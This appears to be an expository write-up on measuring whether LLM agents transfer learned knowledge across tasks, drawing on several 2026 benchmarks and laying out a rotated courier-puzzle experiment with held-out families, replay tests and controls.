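*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how much agents benefit from seeing an answer and from seeing a method. An agent first attempted a calculation on one input. It then received either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and code, and attempted the same calculation on a new input. On 50 tasks, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% after the full explanation and 6% after the answer alone. Across seven models, the gap ranged from 32 to 90 percentage points. Attempts that ended without an answer counted as wrong, so agents that ran out of time may account for part of the gap.

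An old answer can still help with a new input. On tasks that GPT-5.4 answered in every condition, it solved 57% with no example, 74% after an example with the answer alone, and 96% after the full explanation. Practice on the example may have helped, and so may its answer, which an agent can use to check a program before running it on the new input. A team that only checks whether old answers are correct on new puzzles would miss this benefit, so it should also give some agents an old puzzle with its answer and see whether they do better on the new one.

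Cheng and colleagues also built a sequence of seven mystery stories. In each, an agent asks up to 20 questions to uncover a hidden explanation. Knowing one story's explanation doesn't help with the next, but a good way of asking questions might. The agent worked through six stories with progressively shorter hints and saw the official solution after each. It then attempted the seventh without a hint. The researchers rotated the order so that every story came last equally often, and compared each final attempt with an attempt at the same story that didn't follow the other six.

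Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 12.6 points out of 100 from experience with the earlier stories (95% interval 7.4 to 20.0). For the other four models, the intervals included zero. These estimates compare scores on the same story, which separates the benefit of experience from the loss of hints. Judged by raw scores, Qwen 3.6 Plus would have seemed to get worse, because it fell from 86 points on the first story to 37 on the last as the hints disappeared.

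Each model had up to 84 pairs of attempts, but these came from only seven stories. Cheng and colleagues resampled whole stories, keeping translations and repeats together, so the intervals reflect the small number of stories. They estimate that the test can detect differences of about 10 to 15 points, so smaller gains in the other models remain possible.

### A shared mechanism in a different system

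The transfer tests in *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) kept one mechanism and changed almost everything else. In this benchmark, an agent investigates a simulated system, such as two populations competing for food. It buys experiments and writes a program of equations to predict the system's behaviour. For the transfer tests, a generator put the same piece of an equation into two systems, where it acted on different variables and had different equations around it. A control system was identical to the second system, except that another expression replaced the shared piece.

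Agents that started with a correct program for the first system solved the related system in 15 of 42 attempts (36%), compared with 5 of 64 (8%) for agents without one. On the control system, which lacks the mechanism, there was no clear difference (2 of 42 and 1 of 64). This is evidence that the agents used the mechanism and did not merely benefit from seeing a well-written program.

However, the researchers supplied the correct program in 36 of those 42 attempts. Agents had solved the first system themselves in only six cases, and in five of those their own programs led to a solution of the related system. When agents had not solved the first system, their own programs led to a solution of the related one in 1 of 29 attempts, compared with 7 of 30 for the correct program. A correct mechanism can carry over to a related system, but agents often had not found one.

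The many attempts also cover only four transfer problems. The true program beat a fresh start on all four, but if each problem were equally likely to favour either, all four would favour the same condition one time in eight. Ji and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence about new problems in general than the number of attempts suggests.

Other results on transfer to different tasks are mixed. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, found that agents mostly did worse with skills based on whole tasks than with no memory, while skills based on parts of tasks helped on average. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), memory helped on new tasks only where those tasks still caused the kind of failure the memory corrected. It produced no measurable gain on two sets of airline tasks where agents already scored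 73% and 81%. If agents don't improve on a new task family, the family may therefore need different knowledge, or the agents may already do well on it.

### Building and testing a set of puzzles

A team can build these comparisons into an experiment as follows:

1. Generate many instances of each family and list their valid answers.
2. Check that agents can solve the instances with the right knowledge but often fail without it.
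3. Remove duplicates and try every old answer on every new instance.
4. Assign families and instances to generations at random.
5. Give every arm the same instances in the same order.
6. Keep at least one whole family out of each chain until the final test.
7. Calculate the effect of the notes separately for each family, then compare the families.

For the courier family, a program can choose which two couriers share which two slots, which two of the other couriers each have a forbidden slot, and which slots those are. This gives 10 × 10 × 18 = 1,800 instances, each with six valid timetables. By symmetry, any particular timetable is valid for 5% of the instances, which happens to equal Liu's upper limit.

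Puzzles can look varied and still fail this replay test. If the program always left Ada and Ben in slots 1 and 2 and changed only the other couriers' forbidden slots, it could make 18 instances. An old timetable would work on half of them, so agents could do well by copying even though every generation received a different puzzle.

A difficulty check should establish that success depends on knowledge. Liu admitted a world only if a reference model reached the goal in at least eight of ten lives with the designer's note and at most two of ten without it. Random play could reach the goal at most twice in 2,000 lives. Ji and colleagues gave agents 2.5 to 4 times the experiment budget needed by a procedure that had the true equations. The five-courier puzzle would probably be too easy for a current model, so a real experiment would need more couriers or more complicated conditions.

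Task order can also change the result. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that different agents ranked highest when the same tasks were given in a different order. Using a single random order for both arms keeps the comparison fair, but the result may still depend on that order, so each chain should have its own random order.

The team should define its task families before it sees any results. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) divides 382 workplace tasks in separate ways to test transfer to new tasks, job roles and models. *PlugMem* (2026) splits web tasks using the templates that generated them. It also adds human demonstrations to the agent's memory before the final test, so a gain on that test would not come from the agent's experience alone.

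A high score on a held-out family is only evidence that a stored strategy helped if agents without it did worse. *CORTEX* (2026) stored 400 cases from four families of rules and tested an agent on 100 cases from a fifth. Across eight splits of this kind, the agent completed all 1,000 test cases. On its own, this result shows only that the stored strategy did not prevent success.

### A schedule for the courier experiment

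The courier team could use five families: timetables (T), routes with rules about which address comes first (R), van loading with weight limits (L), delivery zones in which neighbouring districts need different couriers (Z), and locker codes that agents work out from clues (C). Each row of the schedule is one chain, and each letter stands for a new instance from that family.

| Held-out family | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Gen. 6 | Gen. 7 | Gen. 8 |
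|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | L | R | C | Z | R | Z | L | C |
| R | Z | L | T | C | L | C | Z | T |
| L | C | Z | R | T | Z | T | C | R |
| Z | T | C | L | R | C | R | T | L |
| C | R | T | Z | L | T | L | R | Z |

Each chain includes four families twice and omits the fifth. Every family appears once in each generation, so a difficult family cannot make the average rise or fall across generations. The arm without notes uses the same instances, so the difference between the arms at each generation shows whether the notes become more useful. The team could run eight blocks of five chains, drawing a new order for each block, for a total of 40 chains per arm.

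After generation 8, the team gives copies of the chain's last note to three fresh agents. One attempts generation 8's puzzle again, one attempts a new instance of the same family, and one attempts an instance of the held-out family. Two more agents attempt each of these puzzles, one without a note and one with an irrelevant note of the same length. None of these agents passes anything on. The experiment needs 320 runs for the chains with notes, 320 for the arm without notes and 360 for the final tests, or 1,000 in total.

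Suppose agents without notes succeed 30% of the time in all three tests, and irrelevant notes make no difference. If the chain's notes raise success to 80% on the repeated puzzle but leave it at 30% on the other two tests, they probably contain an answer or details of that puzzle. If success rises to 60% on both the repeated puzzle and the new instance but not on the held-out family, the notes contain something specific to the original family. Only a rise on the held-out family would be evidence that the notes contain a more general lesson.

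Agents could score 30% on the held-out family even if they had learned something general. They may have understood a principle but left it out of a short note, or tasks in the new family may not require it. The team could test the last possibility by writing the principle down and giving it to a fresh agent, as Liu did with the designer's notes.

In the final test, some agents attempt generation 8's puzzles without notes, just as the arm without notes did earlier. The schedule therefore also provides an A/A comparison, with 40 runs in each set.

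Five families are still a small sample. Even if notes helped on all five held-out families, chance alone would make all five results agree, in either direction, one time in 16. With six families, this would happen one time in 32. A team that wants its results to generalise to new families should therefore add families before it adds chains.

### Shortcuts and other costs

All instances of a task family may share a shortcut. The trick with Cleo's and Dan's forbidden slots works on all 1,800 courier instances, so agents that inherited it would appear to have become good at scheduling. To expose the trick, the team could add puzzles in which Cleo and Dan have the same forbidden slot. The trick would then assign both couriers to a slot that neither can use, while more general methods would still work.

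Changing a rule without warning gives a stricter test of whether agents check what they have learned. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 256 decision tasks from four families of rules. Partway through a task, the benchmark replaced one relevant factor and reversed the effect of another. Eight models scored 6.2 points higher on average when the rules stayed fixed. Part of that difference may come from the extra work of learning a second rule rather than from reliance on the old one.

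New instances also mean fewer runs of each puzzle. With one run per arm, a team can't tell whether an agent failed because the puzzle was hard or because the run went badly, and it can't estimate the default answer. The team could set aside a few instances and run each many times without notes.

### When to reuse the same puzzle

Reusing exactly the same tasks is the right choice for measuring how much results vary between runs, because changing the tasks would add variation from differences in difficulty. *AgenticVBench* (2026) runs every combination of task set, model and agent software three times, each time in a fresh environment with no shared state.

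Ji and colleagues repeated their investigations with new measurement noise. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash solved 18, 18 and 16 of the 80 systems in three rounds, though not always the same ones. A further attempt had the same outcome as the first on 88% of systems. Unrelated results with these success rates would agree on about 65%, so the agreement reflects real differences between systems as well as the large number that the model never solved.

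Reusing cases is also necessary for studying how agents retry after a failure. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gives agents several attempts at the same case. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, agents exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 37.6% of later attempts when they could not see the record of their failures. When they could, the rate was 10.9%. The experiment measures this repetition, which new cases would remove.

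To study forgetting, a team has to retest the agent on a task it has already attempted. Yang, Zhang and colleagues repeated one test task between other tasks but never stored the agent's work on it, so the agent could not build up answers to the test. They measured forgetting as the average drop from an early score to later scores, counting any rise as zero. Chance alone can make this measure positive. An agent that randomly passed half the time would appear to forget by 25 percentage points, so a team studying forgetting also needs to know how much the score varies when the agent's memory stays the same.
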